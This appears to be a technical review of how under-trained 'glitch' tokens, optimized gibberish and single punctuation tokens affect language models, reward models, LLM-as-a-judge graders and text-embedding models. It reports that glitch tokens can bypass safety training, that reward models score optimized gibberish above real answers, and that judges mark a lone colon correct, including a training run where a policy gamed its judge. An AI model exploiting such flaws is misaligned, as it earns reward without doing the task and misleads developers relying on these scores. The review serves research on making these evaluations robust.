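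A search based on uncertainty can also miss glitch tokens, because a model can be confidently wrong. If it gives one wrong word a probability of 99% and another word the remaining 1%, the entropy is only 0.06, compared with 0.69 for two equally likely words, so the search would rank the token low. Llama 2 7B Chat's repetition of "Mediabestanden" as "hello world" may be such a case, but Wu and colleagues do not give the probability of that answer.

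### Letter counting and under-training

A model can use a word correctly and still miscount its letters, because the word may appear millions of times in ordinary sentences but hardly ever spelled out. In Li and colleagues' examples, Llama 2 7B Chat gives "Bitmap" 7 letters instead of 6, and Llama 2 13B Chat gives "findViewById", a common function name in Android programs, 11 instead of 12. Both counts are off by one, which suggests that the models learned a familiar word's spelling imprecisely more than that the token was missing from their training data.

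In *GlitchPatch*, Tang and colleagues defend the length task by pointing out that at least 80% of each vocabulary passes it. They take this as a sign that the failures depend mostly on the token rather than on a general inability to count. However, a general weakness that mainly affects long or unusual strings would also leave most tokens unaffected.

Their own counts allow a better test, because they include two pairs of models that share a vocabulary but differ in size:

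| Tokens that fail | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Change | Gemma 4 E4B | Gemma 4 31B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 11,733 | 10,049 | −14% | 23,464 | 21,740 | −7% |
| Spelling but not repetition | 4,846 | 3,439 | −29% | 11,688 | 7,820 | −33% |
| Length only | 5,447 | 2,390 | −56% | 13,135 | 6,485 | −51% |

The larger models have about half as many tokens that fail only the length task, but nearly as many that fail repetition. If all three tasks detected the same fault, the counts in the three rows should fall at similar rates. Letter counting therefore seems to be largely a separate problem that improves with the model's general ability. Tokens that fail only the length task make up 15% to 29% of the glitch tokens in the ten models, and there is little reason to expect them to affect a reward or a safety score.

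### Deployed models

Glitch tokens persisted after 2023. *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* (Willison, 2025) describes an exploration of two Chinese models with a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. When told to repeat the string " Nameeee" and write nothing else, the models sometimes treated it as an emoji and sometimes as a mathematical expression.

OpenAI introduced a new vocabulary with GPT-4o and uses nearly the same one in GPT-5 and the open gpt-oss models. It contains the Chinese gambling and adult phrases that Finke found in gpt-oss, many of which OpenAI's models could not translate. The evidence for GPT-6 is weaker. *GlitchPatch* cites a user's bug report about an endless repetition loop, but models can fall into such loops on ordinary text, so the report would be evidence of a glitch token only if someone traced the loop to a particular token.

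*GlitchPatch* also lists Claude Opus 5 among the affected models, but the source it cites points to a different explanation. In *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, Hruss (2026) found that the message "see the below", followed by a line with only a dash, made Claude write what looked like other users' prompts. Hruss first suspected a leak, but came to think that Claude was treating the message as unfinished and continuing it, as a base model would. Claude still responded to the normal meaning of the words, writing proofs after "see the math proof below" and stories after "see the story below". When asked about the invented text afterwards, Claude consistently attributed it to the user.

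Other users had mixed success reproducing the effect. One got it about 70% of the time, and another failed in more than 30 attempts on Anthropic's website but succeeded through the API. Several found that it depended on the punctuation or on how much reasoning the model did first. These results don't suggest a defective embedding row, because the words are common and changing them changes the output in a sensible way. Replacing a suspected glitch token with a paraphrase is therefore a useful test. If the effect persists, the cause is the meaning or format of the prompt.

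In *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, Tang and colleagues found that glitch tokens can bypass safety training, and that the effect transfers between model families, to commercial systems and to models with different tokenizers. They reported the findings to nine providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Under-training alone doesn't easily explain the transfer between tokenizers, because a string that is one token in one vocabulary usually becomes several ordinary tokens in another. In those cases, the odd string itself may confuse the model.

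### From generated text to a single score

These tests all judge text that a model writes, which adds sources of error that a scoring model does not have. A language model may process a token correctly but fail to repeat it because the token's row in the output matrix, which a reward model does not use, is poorly trained. A language model also feeds each token it writes back into its input, so one wrong token can cause errors in the rest of the reply. Li and colleagues found that replies to glitch tokens averaged 199 tokens, compared with 59 for normal tokens. A reward model has no such feedback because it reads the text once and outputs one number.

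For a scoring model, it matters more whether a glitch token changes how the model processes the rest of the text. Tang and colleagues came close to measuring this in *GlitchPatch*. They placed glitch tokens in longer passages and compared the model's behaviour before and after replacing each one with ordinary tokens for the same string. The replacement changed accuracy on questions about neighbouring words by at most 0.2 percentage points. If the glitch tokens had been disrupting how the model processed those words, accuracy should have risen, unless it was already near its maximum.

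Tang and colleagues sampled 1,000 glitch tokens per model and measured how well each of the ten models predicted the 32 tokens that followed. The replacement had a small effect, lowering the loss on those same tokens by 3.8% on average.

Tasks that depended on the glitch token itself went much worse. Five models averaged only 45% accuracy on answering questions about a named entity, copying text exactly and completing code identifiers, and a model failed at least one of these three tasks for 71% of the sampled tokens. This pattern suggests that the damage is usually limited to tasks that depend on the token. A reward model would then misjudge a response mainly when the token matters to its meaning, for instance as a product name or a variable. But Tang and colleagues drew their samples from all tokens that failed any GlitchQuiz task, and strict tests would confirm only a small fraction of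 those as under-trained. An average over such a sample could easily hide large effects from a few tokens.

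## Reward models tested on single tokens and on gibberish

The most direct evidence on reward models comes from experiments that were not designed to study under-trained tokens. One team scored every token in the vocabulary as a complete answer, and others scored long strings of random or optimized nonsense. Their results show where large single-token effects are likely or unlikely.

### Every token as a complete answer

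In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) gave ten open reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as the whole response. The tokens included words, word fragments, code, emoji, whitespace and control tokens. Four of the models are built on Google's Gemma 2, which has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, and six on versions of Meta's Llama 3, which has about 128,000. Nine came from the top twenty of RewardBench, a public leaderboard for reward models, and the tenth was the best model with 2 billion parameters.

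The table shows two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data. The averages and standard deviations cover only the tokens that the Llama and Gemma vocabularies share.

| | Gemma 2 2B backbone | Llama 3.2 3B backbone |
|---|---|---|
| Near or at the top | "LOVE", 4.56 | "freedom", 3.36 |
| Average | −5.28 | −6.78 |
| Standard deviation | 1.40 | 1.61 |
| Lowest score | −9.63 | −11.43 |

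Raw scores are not comparable across all ten models. One model's average is −30.4 and another's is 16.6, while a third gives almost every token a score close to 0.03. But all ten distributions are positively skewed (0.07 to 1.76), with most tokens scoring low and a few scoring far above the rest.

In the two models in the table, the highest-scoring tokens are six or seven standard deviations above the average, while the lowest are only about three below it. If the scores followed a normal distribution, the lowest of 128,000 would be more than four standard deviations below the average. The lowest scores are also close together. In the Llama-based model, the bottom four are −11.43, −11.31, −11.06 and −11.00. So no token in either model scores far below all the others, at least as an answer to this question.

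Of the 22 lowest-scoring tokens that Christian and colleagues list for the Llama-based model, 18 are pieces of code, such as ".assertFalse", ".startswith" and "(struct". They don't look under-trained, since half of them have fairly low token numbers (below 30,000, and only 5,747 for ".setText"). They are also bad answers to the question, so the reward model is right to score them low. A glitch token would be a meaningless answer too, so in this test only a high score for one would be a failure.

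The clearest candidates for such a failure are in a reward model built on Llama 3 8B. Its 20 highest-scoring tokens include the programming names ".Nullable", ".fromLTRB" and "InterruptedException", and its second-highest is the control token that marks the end of a text. None of these is a sensible answer. The end-of-text marker is unlikely to be under-trained, because it normally follows every document in a language model's training data. It may have scored highly because it made the response look empty or changed the position at which the score is read.

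No reserved or unused token appears among the 20 highest and 20 lowest tokens of any of the ten models. Land and Bartolo confirmed 0.43% of Llama 3 8B's vocabulary as under-trained. If those tokens were spread evenly over the ranking, the 240 extreme tokens of the six Llama-based models would include only about one of them, so finding none would be unsurprising. Some of the odder code fragments on the lists may also be under-trained. The lists do show that under-trained tokens don't dominate the extremes.

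They also contain possible signs of the fine-tuning gap. In another Llama-based model, nine of the 20 lowest-scoring tokens are in Persian, Arabic, Korean or Russian. Some mean "war" or "Iraq", but others are the Persian words for "September", "countries" and "skin". If the preference data were mostly English, the scores of such words would be left largely to chance. But a Gemma-based model's 20 lowest-scoring tokens include the common English words "glanced", "airlines" and "semesters", so a strangely low score does not by itself indicate missing data.

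Christian and colleagues also ranked tokens by the probability that the Gemma language models assign them as an answer, and under-trained tokens do appear in these rankings. Gemma's unused tokens make up much of the bottom of one list for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. For the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, about half of the 20 least probable tokens are old spellings with the long s, which Land and Bartolo had found under-trained in the first Gemma models. The reward model built on Gemma 2 2B has none of these among its highest- or lowest-scoring tokens. This is unsurprising, because their low probability comes mostly from their output rows, which affect the reward only as input vectors.

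Two further tests would have made the experiment much more informative about glitch tokens. Christian and colleagues did not compare their rankings with any indicator of under-training, such as row length or cosine distance. They published every token's score, and the backbones are open, so this comparison would not require training anything. They also did not insert tokens into normal answers. A token that scores −7 on its own might ruin the score of a good 200-word answer or leave it unchanged, and we can't predict which from the token's score alone.

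### Word frequency

The closest Christian and colleagues came to testing under-training was a regression of reward on the logarithm of word frequency. They used three prompts, which asked for the "greatest", the "best" and the "worst" thing ever, and ran the regression with and without controlling for sentiment, since positive words tend to be more common. The table gives the number of models, out of ten, in which more frequent words received significantly higher rewards:

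| Prompt | Without sentiment control | With sentiment control |
|---|---|---|
| "Best" | 10 | 2 |
| "Greatest" | 8 | 5 |
| "Worst" | 7 | 8 |

Christian and colleagues compare this to the mere-exposure effect, in which people come to like what they have often seen, and suggest that word frequencies carry over from the backbone into the reward. The result for "worst" is the strongest support for this, because the preference for common words there can't come from a preference for positive ones. The results for the two positive prompts are less reliable. "Best" and "greatest" mean nearly the same thing, and the models score tokens almost identically for both, but the effect remains after the control in two models for one prompt and in five for the other.

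Another possible explanation is that common words are better one-word answers than rare ones, which are often technical, archaic or obscure. A person asked for the worst thing ever would also choose "war" over an uncommon disease.

The frequencies come from a word list based on the British National Corpus, a collection of British English. The list doesn't cover code, word fragments, other languages or control tokens, so it leaves out nearly all the tokens that a screen would flag. The trend describes words that the backbone learned well, and there is no particular reason for it to hold for tokens that almost never appeared in the training text, because training barely changed their embedding rows. If it did hold, those tokens would lower the reward.

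### Influence of the backbone

The ten models rank tokens more alike if they share a backbone. By itself, the backbone explains 27% of the variation in how similar two models' rankings are. When Christian and colleagues also accounted for the models' leaderboard positions, the backbone's contribution became small (a coefficient of 0.05, against 0.69 for leaderboard position). Ten models are also too few to separate the effect of the backbone from everything else that differs between developers.

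Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) later dealt with this problem in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* by training reward models on Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with the same data and settings. They had noticed that Llama-based reward models favour words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", while Gemma-based ones favour words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". The backbones show the same difference in the probabilities they give these words.

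During training on about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two reward models narrowed for about the first third of the run, then stayed roughly constant. With a larger dataset, narrowing the gap substantially took around 100,000 comparisons or more. A reward model built on Qwen still differed from the other two after that much training.

Preference data should often contain common words like "love" and "freedom". If tens of thousands of comparisons don't fully replace what the backbone learned about these words, the reward model should keep even more of the backbone's treatment of a token that appears in no comparison. This is an inference, because Christian and colleagues measured only words with a clear meaning. For an under-trained token, the inherited treatment is an accident of training rather than a bias towards some value.

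Two less common kinds of reward model do use output rows, and rare tokens cause more obvious trouble there. The first kind is implicit. Any two language models define a reward, which is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that they give a response. When Christian and colleagues computed this ratio for single tokens, they found that it could be very large for junk tokens that neither model would ever write. Suppose one model gives a junk token a probability of 10⁻¹² and the other gives it 10⁻⁹, while "Freedom" rises from 0.05 to 0.5. The log ratio is 6.9 for the junk token and only 2.3 for "Freedom". To correct this, they multiplied the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

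score = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

This weighting gives 0.63 for "Freedom" and about 0.000000003 for the junk token. It works for comparing two models, but the implicit reward that some training methods rely on does not include it.

The second kind is a reward model that outputs a separate reward for every possible next token, so that a search can compare them all at once. *Saffron-1* (2025) describes such a model and uses the gradient of the output layer to prove that rewards for tokens missing from the training data may be arbitrary. The search therefore considers only tokens that occurred in that data. The argument resembles the earlier one about embedding rows, but here an unconstrained row produces the reward itself rather than one of many inputs to it, so the error is more direct.

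### Random strings

Strings of random tokens contain far more under-trained tokens than real text does, so scoring them accidentally tests how much these tokens affect the reward. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, scored 30,000 strings of 1,024 random tokens with two reward models. One is based on Pythia 1.4B and the other, Starling 7B-alpha, on Llama 2 7B Chat. They wanted to know whether extreme rewards are common enough to undermine reinforcement learning.

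Llama 2 has 32,000 tokens, so each token should appear in about 3% of the strings, or more than 900 of them. If one token always added a very large amount to the reward or subtracted it, the strings containing that token would form a second peak in the distribution. The distribution for Starling has a single peak and a slight right skew. One plot shows an outlier, but such a token would produce hundreds. The rewards from the Pythia-based model look approximately normally distributed.

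In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) used random strings of 2,048 tokens as a baseline. Their main target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2. They scored eight random strings for each of 100 prompts. The strings received an average reward of −3.42, compared with +17.48 for answers written by GPT-5, and no string scored higher than the GPT-5 answer to the same prompt.

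At the rate that Land and Bartolo found for Llama 3 8B, a random string of this length contains about nine under-trained tokens, different ones each time. Llama 3.1 also has about 250 reserved tokens, which would add another four if the sampling included them. Yet the lowest and highest of the eight rewards for a prompt averaged −4.16 and −2.33, a difference of only 1.8. If even a few percent of under-trained tokens moved the reward by 10 points wherever they appeared, the difference would be much larger.

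The results of both studies are therefore evidence against the existence of a token that shifts the reward by a large fixed amount in any context. They are weaker evidence about tokens that lower the reward only in good text, because a response of random tokens already has a low reward, and one more strange token may not lower it further.

### Gibberish found by optimization

Random strings score badly, but Zhang and colleagues showed that some gibberish scores extremely well. They used reinforcement learning to search for high-scoring nonsense in two different ways, and both succeeded against two reward models:

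| Text scored | Llama-based: average reward | Llama-based: share above GPT-5 | Qwen-based: average reward | Qwen-based: share above GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answers | +17.48 | – | +8.12 | – |
| Random strings | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |
| First set of optimized strings | +33.64 | 97.6% | +16.86 | 97.9% |
| Second set of optimized strings | +43.78 | 100% | +14.81 | 92.9% |

One prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The Llama-based model gave GPT-5's story a reward of 30.63. It gave 43.75 to a string that repeated "Enumeration", "Concat" and "BrowserAnimationModule" among punctuation and fragments of several languages. The Bradley-Terry formula converts this difference of about 13 into a predicted probability of more than 99.999% that people would prefer the gibberish.

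Under-trained tokens may be a cause in the first set against the Llama-based model. The example that Zhang and colleagues print repeats the name of one reserved token, number 247, over and over, probably because of how they built the strings. Qwen3-8B wrote the strings, and its vocabulary has over 20,000 more tokens than Llama's. Any token number too high for Llama's vocabulary became the last entry in that vocabulary, which appears to be this reserved token. The search therefore had thousands of ways to produce a token that a language model would otherwise almost never write.

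The reward model may not have received the reserved token as a single token. Zhang and colleagues converted each string to text before scoring it, and the tokenizer then split the text into tokens again. Depending on its settings, a tokenizer either turns the name of a control token back into that token or splits the name into ordinary tokens.

Other results suggest that the reserved token was not necessary. The second set scored ten points higher against the same reward model, even though its method did not convert ordinary tokens into special ones, and the words in the printed example are common in program code. In the test against the Qwen-based reward model, a Llama model wrote the text. Its token numbers all fit into Qwen's larger vocabulary, so none needed replacing, yet the first method still beat GPT-5 in 97.9% of cases.

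The effect of length is also evidence against a single bad token as the cause. Zhang and colleagues truncated the strings in the first set at intervals of 256 tokens and scored the results. The shortest pieces had negative rewards. The average reward stayed below GPT-5's up to 1,792 tokens, where it was about +7, then jumped to over +30 at the full 2,048. In the printed example, the reserved token occurs near the beginning, so its presence alone can't explain the jump.

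The cause is unclear. The strings may need a certain length, or the reward model may respond strongly to something in the last 256 tokens, possibly a single token. Cutting the strings at smaller intervals near the end, or scoring the last part alone, would help distinguish these explanations. Zhang and colleagues ran the length test only on the first set against the Llama-based model, so the second set may behave differently.

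Christian and colleagues had already searched for strings with extreme scores in their smallest reward model, which is based on Gemma 2 2B. The lowest single token scored −9.63, the lowest string of about three tokens −12.59, and the lowest of the longer strings −16.97. The lowest score fell as the strings got longer, which suggests that many tokens contributed. The prompts differed slightly, since the one for the longer strings did not ask for an answer "in one word". The low-scoring strings consist mostly of code debris, and several contain the start-of-text marker in the middle of the response.

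One fragment in these strings, "expandindo", is also among the 20 least probable tokens in two of the lists for Gemma 2 9B, so it may be under-trained. Several others, such as "pymysql" and "fetchone", are ordinary names in database programming. A search that used whatever tokens worked, under-trained or not, would probably produce this kind of mixture.

*Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025) found that tokens that are rare in the training data appear more often in optimized prompts than in natural ones. It suggests that these tokens may be under-trained and so give the search a stronger signal. However, most tokens in any vocabulary are rare, so random strings would also contain more rare tokens than natural text. Concluding that optimization favours rare tokens would require comparing optimized prompts with random strings. The paper also concerns language models, not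 reward models.

Deleting or replacing the suspected tokens in a finished string would show whether they affect the reward. If the reward stayed above 30 after every under-trained token was replaced with a common one, under-training would be irrelevant to the result. Until someone runs this test, the most likely explanation is that gibberish gets high rewards through patterns of many tokens, most of them ordinary.

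### Common tokens that mislead reward models and judges

Very common tokens can also change a score sharply. In the same small Gemma-based reward model, "LOVE" scored about 4.6 as an answer to the "greatest thing" question, and 9.05 when placed between pairs of asterisks, which usually mark bold text. The asterisks add nothing to the answer, yet the score gap corresponds to a predicted probability of about 99% that people would prefer the version with them. Chat models use bold text constantly, so the reward model has probably learned to associate it with good answers.

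Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured a similar weakness in language models that act as judges. Such a judge reads a question, a correct reference answer and a response, and says whether the response is correct. Its "yes" or "no" then serves as a reward for training another model. Zhao and colleagues submitted ten responses with no content, among them a blank space, a comma, a colon, "Solution" and "Thought process:". Every "yes" is an error. For a response that consisted only of a colon, the judges made this error on the following shares of three sets of mathematics problems:

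| Judge | GSM8K (primary school) | MATH (secondary school) | AIME (competition) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 89.2% | 91.7% | 94.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 90.8% | 86.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 23.1% | 29.6% | 5.7% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 15.0% | 53.6% | 50.2% |
| GPT-4o | 24.4% | 10.0% | 1.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 16.9% | 6.4% | 0.0% |

These models are from 2024 and 2025, so newer judges may do better. But the results show that a single-token failure doesn't require a rare token. On MATH, Claude accepted a comma in 9.6% of cases and a colon in 53.6%. On GSM8K, GPT-4o accepted a comma in 0.3% and a colon in 24.4%. Both tokens are among the most frequent in the vocabulary, yet swapping one for the other reversed many decisions. Their rows are thoroughly trained, so a screen based on row length, cosine distance or frequency wouldn't flag them.

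The errors probably come from how the judge approaches its task. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, leaving only the response and the reference answer, Qwen2.5 72B's average error rate fell from 87.6% to 0% on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. Badly trained embeddings are a less likely cause, because removing the question would not change them. The judge may be working out the answer itself, confirming that the reference is right, and outputting "yes" without properly checking the response.

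The results by model size support the same conclusion. In the Qwen2.5 family, models with 7 to 14 billion parameters had low error rates and judged normal responses well, while those with 32 and 72 billion accepted the empty responses more often. Larger models have generally learned more about every token, so under-training would not explain why they did worse.

The error depends on a phrase's meaning as well as its exact tokens. Zhao and colleagues searched for phrases similar to the ones that worked, and found that GPT-4o also accepted "mental process" as a correct answer on 16.1% of GSM8K problems. A defective embedding row would not explain why a paraphrase still works some of the time.

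### Whether reinforcement learning would find a glitch token

Developers train chat models with reward models through reinforcement learning. The chat model (the policy) writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring responses more likely. If an under-trained token raised the reward by mistake, the policy might learn to use it everywhere. Christian and colleagues left open how the oddities they found would interact with the usual safeguard, a penalty for moving too far from the original model. With this penalty, as Kwa and colleagues write it, training maximises

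E[r] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the policy, π₀ is the model before training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the responses y that the policy writes. The policy that maximises this expression has a simple form, which Christian and colleagues also use (in their notation, β is the inverse of the β here):

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

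Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. A response's new probability is proportional to its original probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

Suppose that the original model uses the token u in one of 10⁸ responses, and that u adds Δ to the reward of any response it appears in. Under the optimal policy, the odds of a response containing u are then about 10⁻⁸ × exp(Δ/β). With β = 0.1, this gives:

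| Extra reward Δ | exp(Δ/β) | Share of responses with u under the optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 148 | 0.00015% |
| 1 | 22,000 | 0.022% |
| 1.84 | 10⁸ | 50% |
| 2 | 4.9 × 10⁸ | 83% |
| 3 | 1.1 × 10¹³ | 99.999% |

Use of the token rises abruptly, from almost no responses at an extra reward of 1 to practically every response at an extra reward of 3. The turning point is β × ln(10⁸) = 1.84, which is also the maximum penalty for a policy that always uses u and otherwise writes as before. Rewards in the experiments above differ by far more than that, so the penalty alone would not protect against a token with a large positive error.

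Long gibberish is different, because the penalty applies to every improbable token. The best string that Kwa and colleagues found for Starling had 133 tokens and a log-probability of about −1,340 under Llama 2 7B Chat, or roughly −10 per token. They calculated that a policy using this string in 1% of its responses would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. For a policy that uses u in 1% of its responses, the divergence is only

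0.01 × ln(0.01/10⁻⁸) ≈ 0.14

With Δ = 3, the gain is about the same 0.03, at a hundredth of the cost.

The penalty would be even larger for the strings that Zhang and colleagues found. At a divergence of 10 per token, a 2,048-token string has a total divergence of about 20,000, which subtracts 2,000 points of reward at β = 0.1. Their best strings score 26 points above the GPT-5 answers. Repetition makes later tokens easier to predict, so the actual divergence would be lower, but it would have to fall below about 0.13 per token for the 26-point gain to exceed the penalty. Zhang and colleagues searched without any penalty, so their results show which strings a reward model can score highly, but a policy trained with a normal penalty would have little incentive to write such text.

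So the optimal policy under a penalty is more vulnerable to one glitch token than to a page of gibberish. But training may never come near that optimum, because the policy learns only from responses it writes. If u appears in one of 10⁸ responses, a run with a million responses has a 1% chance of producing it. A single high reward would then make the token slightly more likely, but even if its probability doubled, the next occurrence would take about 50 million more responses on average. The formula for π* does not account for this, because it covers all responses, including those the policy has never tried.

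The figure of 10⁻⁸ is realistic for some tokens, such as Jamba's start-of-text symbol. A policy with the same backbone as the reward model also inherits the output rows that make unseen tokens improbable. The tokens that the reward model is most likely to score wrongly are therefore often the ones the policy is least likely to generate.

Tokens in the fine-tuning gap don't have this protection. A code fragment or a foreign word might appear in one of 10,000 responses, or about 100 times in a run of a million responses. The turning point for such a token is only 0.92. If the reward model overrates it, the policy can encounter the token during training and gain reward by using it more often.

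Common tokens are even easier for a policy to find, and this has happened in training. Zhao and colleagues discovered their judges' weakness when a training run collapsed. The policy had begun to answer with only phrases such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge, Qwen2.5 72B, kept marking as correct. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens while the KL divergence rose sharply. These phrases are natural ways to begin an answer, so the policy only had to stop early, not discover an unlikely token.

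A glitch token could still enter training through a user's prompt, and a policy attempting to quote it may produce it far more often than once in 10⁸ responses. Even if only 0.1% of attempts succeeded, a million responses to such prompts would contain the token about a thousand times. Reward models also score text that no policy wrote, for example when developers use them to filter datasets, and in those cases it doesn't matter how rarely a language model writes the token.

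## Experiments on text-embedding models and classifiers

A text-embedding model turns a text into one vector, which lets search software find related documents by comparing vectors. The usual measure is cosine similarity, where higher values mean more similar texts. Like reward models, embedding models are usually made by further training a pretrained backbone, and they keep its vocabulary. Researchers have searched 40 embedding models for tokens that distort the result when added to ordinary sentences, a test that the reward-model experiments did not include.

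### A competition scored by similarity

The search followed a 2024 Kaggle competition. Contestants saw a text and a language model's rewrite of it, and had to guess the instruction given to the model. Their score was the cube of the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the guess and the true instruction from Google's sentence-T5.

Yüksel explains in *Adversarial inputs in embedding spaces* that vague guesses such as "Make this text better" did well on average because they lie near the centre of the embedding space. A simple search did better by trying every token at each position in the guess and keeping the one with the highest average similarity to a pool of instructions. One result, "Text this PieceICWLISHTION aslucrarea", outscored every natural sentence. It ends in "lucrarea", Romanian for "the work", which the winning entry also repeated at the end of its guesses.

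### The definition of a sticky token

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Sticking to the Mean*, found that "lucrarea" doesn't always raise the similarity. Repeated often enough, it pulls the similarity of two sentences towards about 0.8 in the base version of sentence-T5, which is also the average similarity u between two tokens in that model's vocabulary. They call a token t sticky if, for all sentences s₁ and s₂,

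|Sim(s₁, s₂ with n copies of t) − u| ≤ ε

whether the copies are at the start, at the end or in random places. They used eight copies. With ε = 0.11 for sentence-T5 base, these have to bring the similarity to between about 0.69 and 0.91.

Testing every token on every pair of sentences would take too long, so the detector works in four steps:

1. Keep only sentence pairs whose similarity is below u.
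2. Discard tokens that the tokenizer cannot decode or never produces from text.
3. Insert each remaining token into five of the pairs and keep the 2% with the highest scores.
4. Test those candidates on all the pairs from step 1, and accept the ones that meet the definition every time.

The score in step 3 is

(M⁺ + αF⁺) / (M⁻ + βF⁻ + Sim(s₁, t) + γ)

M⁺ and M⁻ are the total rise and fall in similarity, F⁺ and F⁻ are the shares of pairs whose similarity rises and falls, and α, β and γ are small constants. Dividing by Sim(s₁, t) lowers the score of tokens that raise the similarity because they are close in meaning to the sentence. Tokens that increase similarity score higher, so the search would miss a token that makes related texts look unrelated.

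The detector found 868 sticky tokens in 40 models from 14 families. Each model had between 2 and 103, making up at most 0.15% of its vocabulary. The total counts a token once for each model in which it is sticky, so T5's end-of-text marker alone contributes 12. The counts are hard to compare between models because ε depends on each model's candidates and ranges from 0.025 to 0.209.

### Sticky tokens and under-training

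Of the 868 tokens, 64 are control or other special tokens and 191 contain characters outside the English alphabet. The remaining tokens, roughly 70%, include many ordinary words such as "hello", "human", "village" and "carpet". Chen and colleagues did not compare their lists with row lengths, cosine distances or token counts, so nobody knows how many of the tokens a screen based on those measures would have caught. A screen that caught every token in the first two groups but no others would find 29%.

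The real figure may well be lower, because many of the special tokens are thoroughly trained. T5's end marker and the markers that open and separate texts in BERT, an older Google model, appear throughout training. T5's pretraining also depends on its numbered placeholders, which Chen and colleagues describe as unused. The placeholders replace stretches of text, and the model has to supply the missing words. With the standard settings, an input of 512 tokens has about 28 gaps, numbered 0 to 27. The vocabulary has 100 placeholders, but all the sticky ones printed as examples (0, 9, 18, 19, 25, 26 and 27) fall in that range.

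Conversely, the test probably left out the BERT tokens most likely to be under-trained. Step 2 removed 6,823 of the 30,522 tokens in BERT's vocabulary, which is almost exactly the total of its 994 reserved entries and its roughly 5,800 fragments that can only continue a word. The reserved entries hardly ever occur in real input, but the fragments do.

"Lucrarea" may be under-trained, since T5's vocabulary covers Romanian while most of its training text was English. It is sticky in all three tested models built on T5's base version, which suggests they inherited the problem from it. The four models built on Mistral 7B have much less in common. They have 2, 17, 31 and 46 sticky tokens, and the published examples range from "village" in one model to "который", a very common Russian word for "which", in another. In these models, the later training seems to matter more than the backbone's embedding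 rows.

### Effects on retrieval, clustering and classification

Chen and colleagues then added sticky tokens to the texts of 16 benchmark tasks, increasing their length by 10%, and compared the results with those for randomly chosen tokens. Higher scores are better:

| Model and task | Nothing added | Random tokens | Sticky tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| sentence-T5 base, medical retrieval (NFCorpus) | 28.6 | 28.5 | 13.7 |
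| sentence-T5 base, scientific retrieval (SciFact) | 45.8 | 44.6 | 26.8 |
| sentence-T5 base, clustering of biology papers | 23.1 | 20.0 | 15.0 |
| Instructor base, scientific retrieval | 57.9 | 57.7 | 43.5 |
| Instructor base, clustering of biology papers | 26.4 | 18.1 | 26.1 |
| gte-Qwen2-7B, medical retrieval | 40.3 | 40.6 | 34.5 |
| UAE-Large, scientific retrieval | 73.9 | 74.5 | 72.6 |

The largest loss in retrieval was 52%, and the same model lost up to 35% in clustering. Most models lost much less. Over the three retrieval tasks and eleven models, sticky tokens lowered scores by an average of 3.0 points more than random tokens did, and three models account for most of that difference. gte-Qwen2-7B, one of the largest models, lost 15% in medical retrieval, although Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models are more robust.

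The classification tasks are closer to what a safety classifier does. On average, sticky tokens lowered scores by only 0.9 points more than random tokens did, and in 13 of 33 comparisons the random tokens lowered scores more. The texts are short, such as questions from bank customers, so adding 10% often means adding only one or two tokens, which is the closest the experiment comes to a single-token test.

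### Eight copies or one

Part of the effect arises because Sentence-T5 averages the final vectors of all the tokens in a text. Suppose that a 20-token sentence has a similarity of 0.60 to another sentence, that an inserted token has a similarity of 0.80 to both, and that all vectors have the same length. One copy of the token makes up 1/21 of the average and raises the similarity to 0.615. Eight copies make up 8/28 and raise it to 0.686, almost enough to meet the definition. In practice, common words have less influence than this. Repeating "and" changed the similarity much less than repeating "lucrarea", perhaps because the vector for "and" takes on more of the surrounding text's meaning.

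Sticky tokens may have more influence because they receive so much attention from other tokens. Chen and colleagues measured how much attention the other positions gave to a token added to each of 1,000 Wikipedia sentences, using sentence-T5 base. Weights above 0.4 were more common for sticky tokens than for random ones. In a text of 21 tokens, evenly spread attention would give each token about 0.05. The difference between the two groups grew in the last six of the twelve layers, similar to what Zhang and colleagues saw with glitch tokens in Llama 2. But the experiment covered only one model, whose sticky tokens include the end marker, which may attract attention for unrelated reasons. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether blocking the attention would remove the stickiness.

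The way a model combines its token vectors affects how much one token can change the output. *DiFA* (2026), a method for finding abnormal words in a text, notes that averaging can dilute a rare but decisive token, while taking the maximum may give too much weight to an isolated peak. A reward model usually uses only the vector at the last position. Musacchio, Semeraro and Glavaš (2026), in *Mind Your Special Tokens!*, found that this design made embedding models for images and text highly sensitive to whether the input ended in punctuation or a line break. A final full stop can therefore matter more than a strange token in the middle of the text. Adding a dedicated end marker removed this sensitivity.

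If a reward model had sticky tokens, they would probably pull scores closer together rather than always raise or lower them, though no experiment has tested this. Suppose a token moves the final hidden state 30% of the way to a fixed point with a reward of −2. Because the head is linear, a reward of 6 falls to 3.6, and a reward of −6 rises to −4.8.

### Rare tokens with planted effects

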